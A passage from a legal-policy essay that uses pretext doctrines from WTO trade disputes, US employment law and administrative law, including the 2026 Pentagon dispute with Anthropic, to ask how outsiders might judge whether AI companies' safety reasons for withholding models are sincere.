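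The Appellate Body was therefore right to strike out the sign that repeated another, but it may have left some overlap in the rest. The first two warning signals both describe the gap between salmon and the other fish. The second additional factor also overlaps with the third warning signal, because the officials gave more weight to unknowns in the final version than in the draft. That change helped turn a favorable recommendation into an unfavorable one, and it also produced the vague statements of possibility that made the document inadequate as a risk assessment. The five remaining signs are worth perhaps three independent ones. That is still a respectable case, but anyone who compiles a list of suspicious facts about an AI company should check it for similar overlap.

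### Why the hormones ban passed

Nine months earlier, the WTO Appellate Body had reached the opposite result on European beef. The European Communities banned growth hormones in cattle but let pig farmers use carbadox and olaquindox, two antibacterial feed additives that also make animals grow faster. The Appellate Body agreed that this difference was unjustifiable. According to a 1998 statement on the University of Reading's website, it rejected a second comparison, between the hormones that farmers add and those that occur naturally in food. The comparison with pig additives satisfied the first two elements of Article 5.5, but the Appellate Body found neither discrimination nor a disguised restriction on trade.

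The state of the science does not explain why the salmon and hormones cases came out differently, because neither government had a proper risk assessment. In the salmon case, the Appellate Body treated the lack of a proper assessment as a strong indication that a measure is not really about health, so the two rulings are not entirely consistent.

The more important difference is how the two governments reached their decisions. European officials could point to the veal scandal, the public anxiety that followed it, and a ban that applied to their own farmers. These facts made it believable that they had a reason other than protecting the beef industry. They also help explain the inconsistency, since frightened people react more to scandals than to measured risks, and may sincerely fear hormones in beef while ignoring additives in pork. Australia had no comparable explanation for its officials'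 change of mind.

An AI company that acts out of real but poorly supported fear would benefit from similar records. If its staff argued about the danger in messages written before anyone had to defend the decision, those messages could show that an inconsistent policy was honest.

### Whether a milder measure would have worked

Article 5.6 prohibits a government from restricting trade more than it needs to in order to get the protection it wants. The idea is that someone who only wants safety has no reason to refuse an equally safe option that costs other people less. To win, a complainant must identify an alternative that meets all three of these conditions:

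1. It is reasonably available, considering what is technically and economically feasible.
2. It achieves the level of protection that the government has chosen.
3. It is significantly less restrictive to trade than the existing measure.

The Australian officials' final report listed five options worth considering. The strictest required heat treatment, while another required exporters only to gut the fish, as an international standard recommended. The panel found that a combination of certification, inspection and filleting met all three conditions, so Australia had broken Article 5.6.

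The WTO Appellate Body reversed this finding for two reasons. First, the panel had compared the alternatives with the heat-treatment requirement, but the measure in dispute was the ban on uncooked salmon. Second, the panel had inferred how much protection Australia wanted from the measure it applied. The Appellate Body said that the level of protection is an objective and the measure is a means of achieving it. Australia had said it wanted very low but not zero risk, whereas a total ban on uncooked salmon aims at zero. But if a government states its objective too vaguely, judges may infer it from the measure.

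The Appellate Body then tried to decide the question itself but could not, because Australian officials had never properly evaluated how well each option would reduce disease. Without that evaluation, nobody could tell whether any option met the second condition. The Appellate Body left open whether Australia had broken Article 5.6, but said it might well have. Australia's failure to study the alternatives had counted against it under Article 5.1, but helped it avoid a finding of violation under Article 5.6.

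Outsiders would have this problem with an AI company too. They may argue that it could have sold a model to vetted customers, or blocked dangerous requests, instead of withholding the model. To prove this, they need to know how well those safeguards work on that model, and often only the company can test that. A fair reviewer would ask the company to compare the options and would be suspicious if it refused.

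The company's objective may be easier to establish, because many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. If a company's framework allows it to release a certain kind of model with certain protections, and the company withholds such a model anyway, it is being stricter than its own stated objective. It may have a good reason, such as a danger it did not foresee when it wrote the framework, but it should be able to say what the reason is.

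### What Australia did next

Australia lifted its ban in July 1999 and replaced it with import conditions, as Taylor (2000) recounts in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*. It had carried out new risk analyses of salmon, other sea fish and live ornamental fish. Studying the other fish as well as salmon was sensible because a government can remove an inconsistency by relaxing the strict rule or tightening the lax one, and it needs evidence about both to choose.

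Canada also challenged the new rules. In February 2000 the panel upheld all but one provision, finding that the rest had adequate scientific support and were consistent with Australia's treatment of comparable fish. The two governments settled in May 2000. Their letter, reproduced in *Dispute Settlement* (2000), dealt with Australia's requirement that salmon be consumer-ready before leaving quarantine.

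The outcome resembled the 1995 draft recommendation to admit the fish under conditions. This makes it less likely that scientific evidence compelled the officials to recommend a total ban in 1996. But most of the new conditions survived a determined challenge, so officials had not invented the risk of disease. Taylor takes the second ruling as evidence that governments can protect health under the treaty if they do the scientific work properly. Most plausibly, Australia had a real concern about disease and acted on it more strictly than the evidence justified, perhaps partly to help its farmers.

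The state of Tasmania adopted its own restrictions on salmon, and the panel found that these broke the treaty. Tasmania produced most of Australia's farmed salmon, so it had the most to lose from a salmon disease, but its government also had a reason to shield the industry from competition. An interest like this is therefore not evidence for one motive over the other.

### French turkeys before Christmas

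By the spring of 1981, British poultry producers were complaining about French competition. Hansard (1981), the parliamentary record, records that Peter Walker, the agriculture minister, told Parliament in May that a heavily subsidized plant in Brittany was offering turkeys in London for Christmas delivery at far below the cost of production. When a member asked whether he would act alone to protect the industry that Christmas if the European Commission was too slow, Walker declined to say. Asked in the same exchange about unfair American competition, he said he had dealt with it by banning American poultry that did not meet European hygiene standards. In June another minister said the government was considering what else it might do about the French (Hansard, 1981).

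On September 1, 1981, Britain stopped vaccinating against Newcastle disease, a contagious illness of birds, and switched to slaughtering infected flocks. It accepted poultry and eggs only from countries that did the same. Denmark and Ireland qualified, but France did not. Hillman writes in *Technical Barriers to Trade in Poultry* that French exporters moved quickly to comply, but that Britain kept using the rules to restrict imports.

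The European Commission took Britain to court. The treaty that governed trade among member states let them restrict imports to protect animal health, but prohibited disguised restrictions. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, decided in July 1982, the European Court of Justice concluded that Britain's real aim had been to block imports for commercial reasons. It relied on several facts:

- **Pressure.** British producers had urged the government to stop the imports.
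- **Haste.** The government had introduced the policy so quickly that French turkeys missed the 1981 Christmas season.
- **Missing studies.** The government had not done the research that one would expect before a major change in health policy.
- **Late notice.** The letter informing the Commission was dated August 27, five days before the rules took effect, and Britain had not discussed their effect on imports with the other governments concerned.

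Pressure from producers is the weakest of these pieces of evidence, because farmers lobby for protection all the time and a genuine health rule may also please them. But the pressure does show that the government had another possible motive.

An emergency would excuse haste, thin research and short notice. But the government argued that slaughter protects flocks better than vaccination, and that argument would have been just as good in January. Waiting until then would have added little health risk, and it would have given veterinary experts time to examine the plan and other governments time to suggest something milder. Keeping French turkeys out for Christmas was the only thing the government could not have achieved by waiting.

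These facts alone did not settle the case. The court would still have accepted the rules if Britain had shown that animal health left it no other option, but Britain could not. The ruling therefore combines a sincerity test with a kind of support test. A government with a suspicious history has to defend its measure, but it can still succeed by showing that the measure is strictly necessary. WTO judges look at similar facts but avoid language about motives, whereas the European court openly referred to the "real aim".

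The government's later conduct suggests that its motives may have been mixed. In October 1982 it announced revised rules that would allow trade to resume but were stricter in some respects than the Commission had proposed, according to Hansard's *Newcastle disease*. A minister told Parliament that month that British flocks had stayed free of the disease (Hansard, 1982). A government that cared only about turkey sales might have conceded more, though strict rules could also have been a way to keep some protection from imports. The absence of disease is weak evidence of why ministers acted in 1981, since a pretextual ban can still keep out infection.

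The judgment came nearly seven months after the Christmas it concerned. In October and November 1982, British and French officials were still discussing how to resume the turkey trade (Hansard, 1982). A court that takes this long can identify a pretext but can't undo the benefits already gained from it. Such a delay would matter even more for AI, because developers earn much of a model's revenue in its first few months.

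### Innocent explanations

Rules can be inconsistent by mistake, for instance because the people who wrote them forgot that anglers import bait. Mistakes should favor the decider's suspected interest about as often as they hurt it, so a single inconsistency is weak evidence of pretext, and a series that always favors that interest is stronger. How officials respond when someone points out the inconsistency also matters. An honest official who overlooked the bait will either restrict it or explain why it is different. Australia defended its policy until it lost on appeal.

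Separate offices can also produce inconsistent rules. One team at an AI company may withhold a model because of its hacking ability, while another team that has never seen the first team's tests continues to sell an older model with nearly the same score. Both teams could be sincere, in which case the company would deserve criticism for poor coordination, but the first team's reason would not be a pretext. This explanation is weaker once senior managers know about the discrepancy and choose to leave it in place.

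Learning is harder to distinguish from pretext because it leads to different treatment over time. A company might release one model in the spring, discover that criminals are using it to hack hospitals, and withhold a similar model in the autumn. An outsider who compared only the two models would see an inconsistency like Australia's treatment of herring and salmon. The company can answer the suspicion by explaining what it learned in between. Australia's officials had more than a year and a half between their draft and final reports but did not explain what had changed. OpenAI did better with GPT-2 by publishing findings about misuse and detection when it released the final version.

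If changes between drafts count as evidence, officials and companies that expect outsiders to read their drafts may write less candid ones or none at all. The Appellate Body's approach limits this problem by counting a reversal only when it is both substantial and unexplained. Staff who recommend releasing a model in June and withholding it in August would need to add a paragraph explaining why they changed their minds, which is a small burden if they had a real reason.

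Timing is likely to be weaker evidence against AI companies than it was against Britain. Christmas comes once a year, so a rule that takes effect in September for no urgent reason stands out. A leading AI company nearly always has a funding round, a large contract or a rival's launch coming up, so almost any safety announcement will fall close to a commercial event that it might help with. Timing is stronger evidence if the event is rare and the company knew about the danger for months before acting.

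## McDonnell Douglas and the shifting burden of proof

Haste, inconsistency and convenient timing can suggest a pretext but don't prove one. A judge also needs rules for when such clues require the decision-maker to explain itself, and for which side loses if she is still unsure after hearing the explanation. American courts developed such rules for employment disputes, in which the employer usually holds the files and seldom admits to a forbidden motive. The rules come from a 1973 decision about a mechanic who had blocked traffic outside an aircraft factory. Courts now also use them in disputes about age, disability, housing and contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026).

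### The mechanic and the stall-in

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and laboratory technician, worked for the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis from 1956 until August 1964, when the company laid him off in a general staff reduction. Green, a civil rights activist, believed that both the layoff and the company's hiring were racially motivated. In protest, he and others stalled their cars on the main roads to the plant to block the morning shift. At a later protest, someone chained shut the front door of an office building where some of the company's employees were working, though judges disagreed about Green's part in it.

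About three weeks after the second protest, the company advertised for mechanics. Green applied, and the company turned him down because of the protests. He sued under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

The company had an understandable reason not to rehire a man who had tried to block its plant, but it could also have been using the protests as an excuse. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court set out three steps for deciding between these possibilities:

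1. The employee presents an initial case, which lawyers call a prima facie case. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that the company rejected him, and that it then kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for what it did.
3. The employee gets a chance to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

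The first step is easy, but it rules out the most common innocent explanations: that there was no vacancy, or that the applicant could not do the work. If an employer rejects a qualified person for an open job and gives no reason, discrimination is a reasonable guess. Green had completed this step, and the company had cited the protests in response. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that he could attempt the third step, but he lost the retrial.

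### What shifts and what does not

Only the burden of production shifts to the employer at the second step. This is the duty to put forward a reason or some evidence. The employee bears the burden of persuasion throughout, which means that the employee must convince the judge and loses if the evidence is even.

In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), a woman who worked for a state training program had applied to run it. The agency gave that job to a man, then fired her and two colleagues in a reorganization and kept another man as the program's only professional employee. The agency's director testified that the three people he fired did not work well together. An appeals court required the agency to prove that this was its reason and that the man it kept was better qualified. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency only had to produce evidence that would let a judge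 rationally conclude that it had not discriminated.

The appeals court had feared that an employer with such a light duty "may compose fictitious, but legitimate, reasons". The Supreme Court thought employees had enough protection. The employer must give its reason through admissible evidence, such as a manager's testimony, and cannot rely on its lawyer's arguments. The reason must be clear and reasonably specific, so the employee knows what she must disprove. She can also demand documents from the employer and see the files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that investigates discrimination complaints.

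An AI company would probably not meet this standard by saying only that it was withholding a model "for safety." It would have to name the danger it feared, and someone who knew about the decision would have to testify to that.

In 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what follows when a judge disbelieves an employer's stated reasons. Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house in Missouri, had a satisfactory record until he got new superiors in 1984. Within months they had suspended, demoted and fired him, citing rule violations by his subordinates and a threat he made during an argument. The trial judge found that these were not the real reasons. The halfway house had ignored similar and even worse violations by Hicks's colleagues or treated them more leniently, and his supervisor had provoked the argument to get a threat out of him. Hicks still lost, because the judge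 concluded that he had proved "a crusade to terminate him" but not that it was racial rather than personal. The judge noted, among other things, that two Black members of the disciplinary board had recommended disciplining him.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a judge or jury that disbelieves the employer's reason may find discrimination but does not have to. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the employer's reason is true, a 30% chance that the real reason was race and a 20% chance that it was a personal grudge. If she rejects the employer's reason and learns nothing else, the chance that it was race rises to 60%, and the employee should win. If the initial figures for race and grudge were swapped, the chance that it was race would rise only to 40%, and the employee should lose.

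Justice Souter's dissent argued that this was unfair to employees. In his view, an employer that states a reason has limited the dispute to that reason and should lose if it proves false. Otherwise the employee has to refute explanations that the employer never offered but that a judge might find in the record. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that a company usually has to rely on what the employee who made the decision says about his own state of mind, and may repeat that account in good faith even if it is untrue. This is a fair point about any large organization. An AI company's spokesperson, for example, may sincerely repeat a safety reason that an executive made up.

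Some lower courts read the Hicks decision as requiring evidence of discrimination beyond proof that the employer's reason was false. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Reeves v Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). A plumbing manufacturer had fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, for allegedly keeping inaccurate attendance records. He offered evidence that his records were accurate and that the director of manufacturing had made hostile remarks about his age. A jury found in his favor, an appeals court set the verdict aside, and the Supreme Court restored it. The Court held that an initial case of discrimination, combined with proof that the employer's reason was false, can be enough for a jury to find discrimination, though not always. It reasoned that an employer knows best why it acted, so if its explanation is false, discrimination may well be the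 most likely alternative.

The company's president fired Reeves on the recommendation of Chesnut and others. The Court still let the jury consider Chesnut's motives, because there was evidence that he was principally responsible for the firing. Similarly, a board of directors might withhold an AI model for sincere reasons after an executive with a different motive recommended doing so, and anyone investigating the decision would need to examine the executive's motives too.

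The Hicks decision also limits what critics can infer from a false safety reason. If they prove that a company did not withhold its model because of concerns about hacking, they have not yet proved that it lacked computing capacity. It might have wanted publicity or been waiting for a contract. People who only want to know whether to believe the company next time don't need to identify its real motive, but a legal claim that depends on one particular motive would fail without proof of that motive.

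### The usual evidence of pretext

Employees rarely find a memo admitting to the real reason, so they build a case from conduct. The most common kinds of evidence are these:

- The employer changes its explanation. If it blames its budget in March and the employee's attitude in June, at least one account was incomplete. Adding detail to the same account is less suspicious.
- The employer departs from its own policy, for instance by firing someone without the warnings that its handbook requires.
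- The employer treats comparable people better. Hicks showed that colleagues had committed similar or worse violations with little or no punishment. Courts generally want comparators to have held similar jobs and done something about equally serious, which is stricter than the WTO's approach to fish, where one shared disease was enough.
- The employer acts soon after the employee does something it might resent, such as complaining about discrimination.
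- The facts behind the stated reason are false, as Reeves argued about his attendance records.

In McDonnell Douglas, the Supreme Court also allowed statistics about an employer's whole workforce, but it cautioned that they may not be enough to show why the employer rejected a particular person.

In *Brandon Holloway versus Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (August 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the limits of using timing and comparisons with colleagues to prove pretext. Holloway, a white employee, said the company fired him a few weeks after he complained of racial discrimination. His manager denied that he had complained. The company said it fired him for breaking its purchasing rules and charging about $215 of personal spending to a corporate card. Holloway argued that the company had earlier treated the card spending as too minor for dismissal. But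 an internal audit had reported a further purchasing violation in the same month as his alleged complaint, which gave the company an innocent reason to become stricter. The court held that timing alone could not prove pretext. Holloway also believed that colleagues of other races were treated better, but he admitted he was relying on how he and others felt, and he had not used his right to demand records about them.

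### Honest belief

Most courts accept that an employer's reason can be mistaken without being a pretext. A manager who fires a cashier because he believes she stole money has given his real reason, even if someone else turns out to be the thief. Lawyers call this the honest belief defense. In Burdine, the Supreme Court held that misjudging an applicant's qualifications does not by itself make an employer liable, but may be evidence of pretext. The worse the mistake, the harder it is to believe it was honest. Some appeals courts therefore require the employer to show that it reasonably relied on specific facts it had at the time.

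Holloway argued that his second alleged purchasing violation had not broken the company's rules. The Fifth Circuit held that his different reading of the rules did not show that the company's reason was a pretext.

The defense makes the third step a test of sincerity, unlike the WTO's rule on risk assessments. The hypothetical directors who feared poisons without any supporting test would fail under the WTO's rule. They would probably win in an employment court that required only honesty, although a court that also required reasonable reliance might ask what their fear was based on. The directors who lacked computers would pass under the WTO's rule but would probably lose in the court that required only honesty, because test results they never read cannot have motivated them.

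### One case through all three steps

Suppose Amara, who is Black, has worked for six years in a city's water laboratory. She applies to become a shift supervisor, but the manager rejects her and advertises the job again.

She completes the first step by showing that she was qualified, that the city turned her down and that it kept looking. The city must now give a reason for rejecting her. The manager testifies that she filed eleven test reports late in the past year and that he wanted someone punctual. This reason is specific enough for her to answer, whereas she could have objected that "not the right fit" was too vague. At this stage, he does not have to convince anyone that his reason is true.

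Amara obtains the laboratory's records, which show that only two of her reports were late. What happens next depends on what else she finds:

- A clerk's faulty spreadsheet gave the figure of eleven, and the manager read it the day before he rejected her. His reason was wrong but honest, so she probably loses.
- The clerk made the spreadsheet a week after the rejection, and the manager had recently promoted a white colleague with nine late reports. A judge may infer that the manager invented the reason afterwards to hide a racial motive, and she may win.
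- The spreadsheet came later, but emails show that the manager was saving the job for a friend, and that he had turned away white applicants for the same reason. Punctuality was a pretext, but she loses because the real motive was not racial.

The city's stated fact is equally false in all three versions, so the outcome depends on the dates on the documents and the treatment of other people.

### When there was more than one reason

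The three steps work best when one reason is true and the other is false. Managers often have several reasons at once, and courts have used different rules for such cases.

*Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977) concerned a teacher whose contract the school board did not renew. The board cited his call to a radio station about a teacher dress code, which the First Amendment protected, and obscene gestures he had made to students, which it did not. The Supreme Court required the teacher to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor. The burden of persuasion itself then shifted to the board, which could escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech.

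In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Court applied a similar rule to Title VII. An accounting firm had refused to make Ann Hopkins a partner, partly because of complaints about how she treated staff and partly because some partners thought her insufficiently feminine. Congress changed the rule in 1991 to help employees. An employee now wins if race or sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other motives. If the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway, the employee still wins, but the court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire her.

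Other claims require but-for cause, meaning that the employer would not have acted as it did without the forbidden motive. Corbett (2025) explains in *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* that this stricter rule covers age discrimination, racial discrimination in contracts, and retaliation against employees who complain of discrimination. A but-for cause need not be the only cause. If a manager would have promoted an employee had she been punctual, and would also have promoted her had she been white, then her lateness and her race were both but-for causes of the rejection.

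Now suppose that Amara's reports really were late, and that the manager also held something against her that the law forbids him to consider. The table shows how a court would decide the case on these facts under each rule. In practice, which rule applied would depend on whether the forbidden motive was her race, a complaint she had made or a letter she had written to a newspaper.

| Rule | The city would probably have rejected her anyway | The evidence is evenly balanced | She would probably have got the job otherwise |
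|---|---|---|---|
| The stated reason must be wholly false | She loses | She loses | She loses |
| But-for cause | She loses | She loses | She wins |
| *Mt. Healthy* and *Price Waterhouse* | She loses | She wins | She wins |
| Title VII since 1991 | She wins, but without damages or the job | She wins | She wins |

The burden of persuasion matters most in the middle column. There, nobody knows what the manager would have done without the forbidden motive, so the result depends entirely on who had to prove it.

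A motivating-factor rule would condemn nearly every release decision by an AI company, because some commercial motive is almost always present, even though it is usually legal. But-for causation is more informative. One can ask whether the company would have withheld the model if its tests had found no danger, and whether it would have done so if it had computers to spare. If the answer to the first question is no, the safety reason made a difference. If both answers are no, the danger and the shortage of computers were each necessary, and a company that announced only the danger gave a true but incomplete account. With GPT-4, by contrast, Sutskever's statement that secrecy was primarily about competition suggests that OpenAI would have kept the model's details private even without a safety reason.

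### Does the framework still help?

Critics object to the three steps mostly because of how courts use them before trial. An employer can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the ground that there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Judges often apply the McDonnell Douglas steps at this stage and rule against employees who cannot complete them.

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, applied for a new management job at an Ohio state agency. The agency chose a gay woman, and it later demoted Ames and replaced her with a gay man. It said she lacked "vision" and leadership skills, although her performance reviews had been generally positive, according to *Civil Rights Act of 1964*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note. Lower courts dismissed her claim because, in that region, members of a majority group had to present additional evidence that their employer was the unusual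 kind that discriminates against majorities. In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously abolished this requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services*, because Title VII protects every individual alike. The Congressional Research Service notes that judges may still consider such evidence. A sensible rule for AI would similarly let a company's reputation for caution count in its favor, without requiring critics to make a stronger initial case before the company has to explain itself.

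The Court assumed "without deciding" that the McDonnell Douglas steps apply at summary judgment, as Constangy's *Justice Thomas continues to ask litigants to challenge McDonnell Douglas standard* reports. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separately that he was willing to reconsider the framework. He had already argued for doing so that March, when he dissented from the Court's refusal to hear a case about a city employee in California. His main objections are that judges invented the steps with no basis in the statute, that they designed them for trials without juries, and that the steps have confused courts for fifty years. He also thinks the steps demand too much of employees before trial. An employee should only have to show a genuine dispute about whether she suffered discrimination, yet courts may expect her to prove each step. And since 1991 she should be able to win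 even if the employer's stated reason was part of its motive, but the third step seems to require her to show that the reason was false.

Corbett, a law professor at Louisiana State University, accepts the last objection and thinks it justifies abandoning the framework at summary judgment, but he answers some of the others. Judges decide summary judgment motions without a jury, just as they decided early Title VII trials, so the framework's origin does not make it unsuitable. The Supreme Court has also seen the framework used at summary judgment many times without objecting, and in Reeves it explained how the steps fit a test in which the only question is whether a jury could reasonably find for the employee.

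Defenders can also point to the framework's original purpose. In 1985 the Supreme Court described it as a way to give employees their day in court when they lack direct evidence, and the Court has repeatedly warned judges not to apply the steps rigidly. On this view, the problem is judges who treat an aid to reasoning as a checklist. The defense has some force, but courts have misused the framework for decades, and another warning may not change that.

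Corbett agrees with Thomas that the framework has generally not favored employees at summary judgment, and he predicts more settlements and perhaps more trials without it. But win rates would be a poor measure of how often employers give pretexts, because the cases that reach judgment are not a representative sample. Employers with embarrassing documents have good reason to settle before a judge rules, and many employees with weak evidence never sue.

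The Supreme Court has since declined several times to settle the matter. On January 12, 2026, it refused to hear an appeal by a former medical school dean who wanted it to overrule the framework. The Court did not ask the other side for a response, according to JD Supra's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*. In May it turned away another case about the framework's "continued viability", according to Mealey's *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026). Such refusals leave the existing law in place without endorsing it.

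Holloway asked the Fifth Circuit to abandon the steps too. The three judges applied them because their court's earlier decisions required it, but two added that the framework is "wrong". They still agreed that Holloway should lose. He had almost no evidence of discrimination beyond his own impressions, so he would probably have lost under any of the rules in the table, except perhaps one that made the company prove its innocence.

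### Getting a specific reason onto the record

Critics of the framework mostly object to the first and third steps, which courts can use to exclude or compartmentalize an employee's evidence. The second step, which would require a company to state its reason, is the most useful for judging AI companies. Without it, an outsider would have to imagine every reason the company might have had and disprove each one, using documents the company controls. Souter considered that task "utterly impractical" for employees. With a stated reason, the outsider has only one account to check.

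The requirement is also easy for an honest company to meet, since it only has to say what it feared, which test results it relied on, who saw them and when. A dishonest company can invent a reason, but it must commit to details that its own files may contradict. Changing its story later is risky, because anyone can compare the two versions. The requirement works better the sooner the company has to answer. If a company doesn't explain an April decision until the following winter, it can choose a reason that fits everything it has learned since.

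An outsider's initial case might show that the model worked, that customers wanted it, and that the company had released an earlier model with similar results on the relevant tests. The company would then have to explain why it treated the two models differently. The outsider could do little to test that explanation without the test reports and internal messages. Amara could not have shown that the spreadsheet was made after the decision if she had seen only the manager's testimony.

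## The census question and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic: when courts look behind a government's reason

The date on Amara's spreadsheet mattered because a reason worked out after a decision can't have caused it. American courts apply a version of this idea to federal agencies. They judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and ignore better ones its lawyers think of later. Courts rarely go further and ask whether officials believed the reasons they gave. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in 2019, in a case about a census question. In 2026 two courts reached opposite results after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk.

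### Reasons have to come before the decision

The rule against after-the-fact reasons comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganizing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them profit. The SEC said it was applying principles from earlier court decisions on managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found no such principles in those decisions. The SEC's lawyers also argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified the same result. The Court would not uphold the order for that reason, because the SEC had not relied on it when it issued the order. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result for the new reason, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

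So an agency can still get what it wants under the rule, but it has to work out its reasons before it decides. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a new secretary had written a memorandum defending her predecessor's decision to end a program for immigrants who had arrived illegally as children. The decision was nine months old by then, and the Court refused to consider the reasons she had added. An agency may elaborate on its original reasons, or make a new decision for new reasons, but it may not add new reasons to an old decision.

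By this standard, OpenAI's wish to give the field a complete test case, which it cited in November 2019, could have justified a new decision to keep withholding GPT-2, but not its original decision that February.

The rule is a poor test of sincerity because an official who plans ahead can write down a false reason before acting. But courts normally accept the written reason. Since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), they have looked into officials' thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior.

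### The citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a citizen. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Experts at the Census Bureau had advised that the question would discourage some households with noncitizens from responding, and that existing government records would provide better data. Several states and organizations sued, partly because states could lose seats in Congress and federal money if their residents were undercounted.

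Internal documents and testimony contradicted Ross's account:

- Ross began trying to add the question about a week after taking office in 2017, and nothing from that time connected it with voting rights.
- One of his policy officials did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale".
- That official first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration-court office. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither made a request.
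- The Justice Department's civil rights division became interested only after Ross contacted the attorney general himself, and Ross's staff contributed heavily to its letter.
- After sending the letter, the Justice Department declined to discuss other ways of getting the data with the Census Bureau.

The refusal to discuss alternatives is especially telling, because a department that needed better data would want to hear about a better source.

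The Supreme Court decided *Department of Commerce v. New York* in June 2019. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for two different majorities of five and was the only justice in both. He and four conservative colleagues held that the evidence supported Ross's choice to add the citizenship question, since every method had drawbacks and Ross could reasonably accept the risk of losing some responses. He and the four liberal justices nonetheless held that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived", and sent the matter back to the Commerce Department.

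Roberts tried to keep this exception narrow. Officials often take office with policies in mind, and a court may not reject their stated reason merely because they also had others. But the record as a whole conflicted with the only reason Ross gave, and Roberts added that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

The Court never said what Ross's real reason was. It didn't have to, because a federal agency owes the public a genuine explanation whatever its motive, and giving a contrived one is itself a violation. In an employment case, by contrast, Melvin Hicks disproved his employer's stated reasons but lost because he could not show that the real one was racial. The government was about to print the census forms when the Court ruled, and it abandoned the question within weeks.

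Justice Thomas dissented on this point, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh. He objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought judges should not try to work out officials' real motives. He warned that a judge who distrusts an administration can connect innocent facts from a large record into a conspiracy, and that opponents of any policy would now invite judges to do so. Justice Alito went further, arguing that courts had no power to review the choice of census questions at all.

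Thomas's warning is a good one, and it applies to outsiders who study AI companies at least as much as to judges. But in the census case, one of Ross's own officials had understood his task as finding a rationale, so the case did not depend on a clever arrangement of ambiguous facts. The warning has more force when the only evidence is timing and tone.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

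The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. These limits did not trouble the department at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

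That fall the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would do for surveillance. The dispute then moved quickly:

- **February 24, 2026.** Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
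- **February 26.** Amodei publicly refused.
- **February 27.** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- **March 2.** Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page memorandum on the risk.
- **March 3.** Hegseth formally designated the company.
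- **March 4.** Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Each side had now given a safety or security reason, and Hegseth called Anthropic's a pretext, writing that the company's "true objective" was to seize a veto over military operations. This has some support, because Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for any exception to the limits. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would be odd if he wanted a veto.

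Hegseth used two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. Both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress required challenges under § 4713 to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in a federal trial court in California.

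### Judge Lin's order of August 27

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case almost entirely for Anthropic. She held that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and gone beyond what § 3252 allows. She also found the designation arbitrary, applying *Department of Commerce v. New York*, which requires an agency's explanation to match what the record shows about its priorities and how it made its decision.

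The retaliation claim used the mixed-motive rule from *Mt. Healthy*, so the government had to prove that it would have done the same thing without Anthropic's speech.

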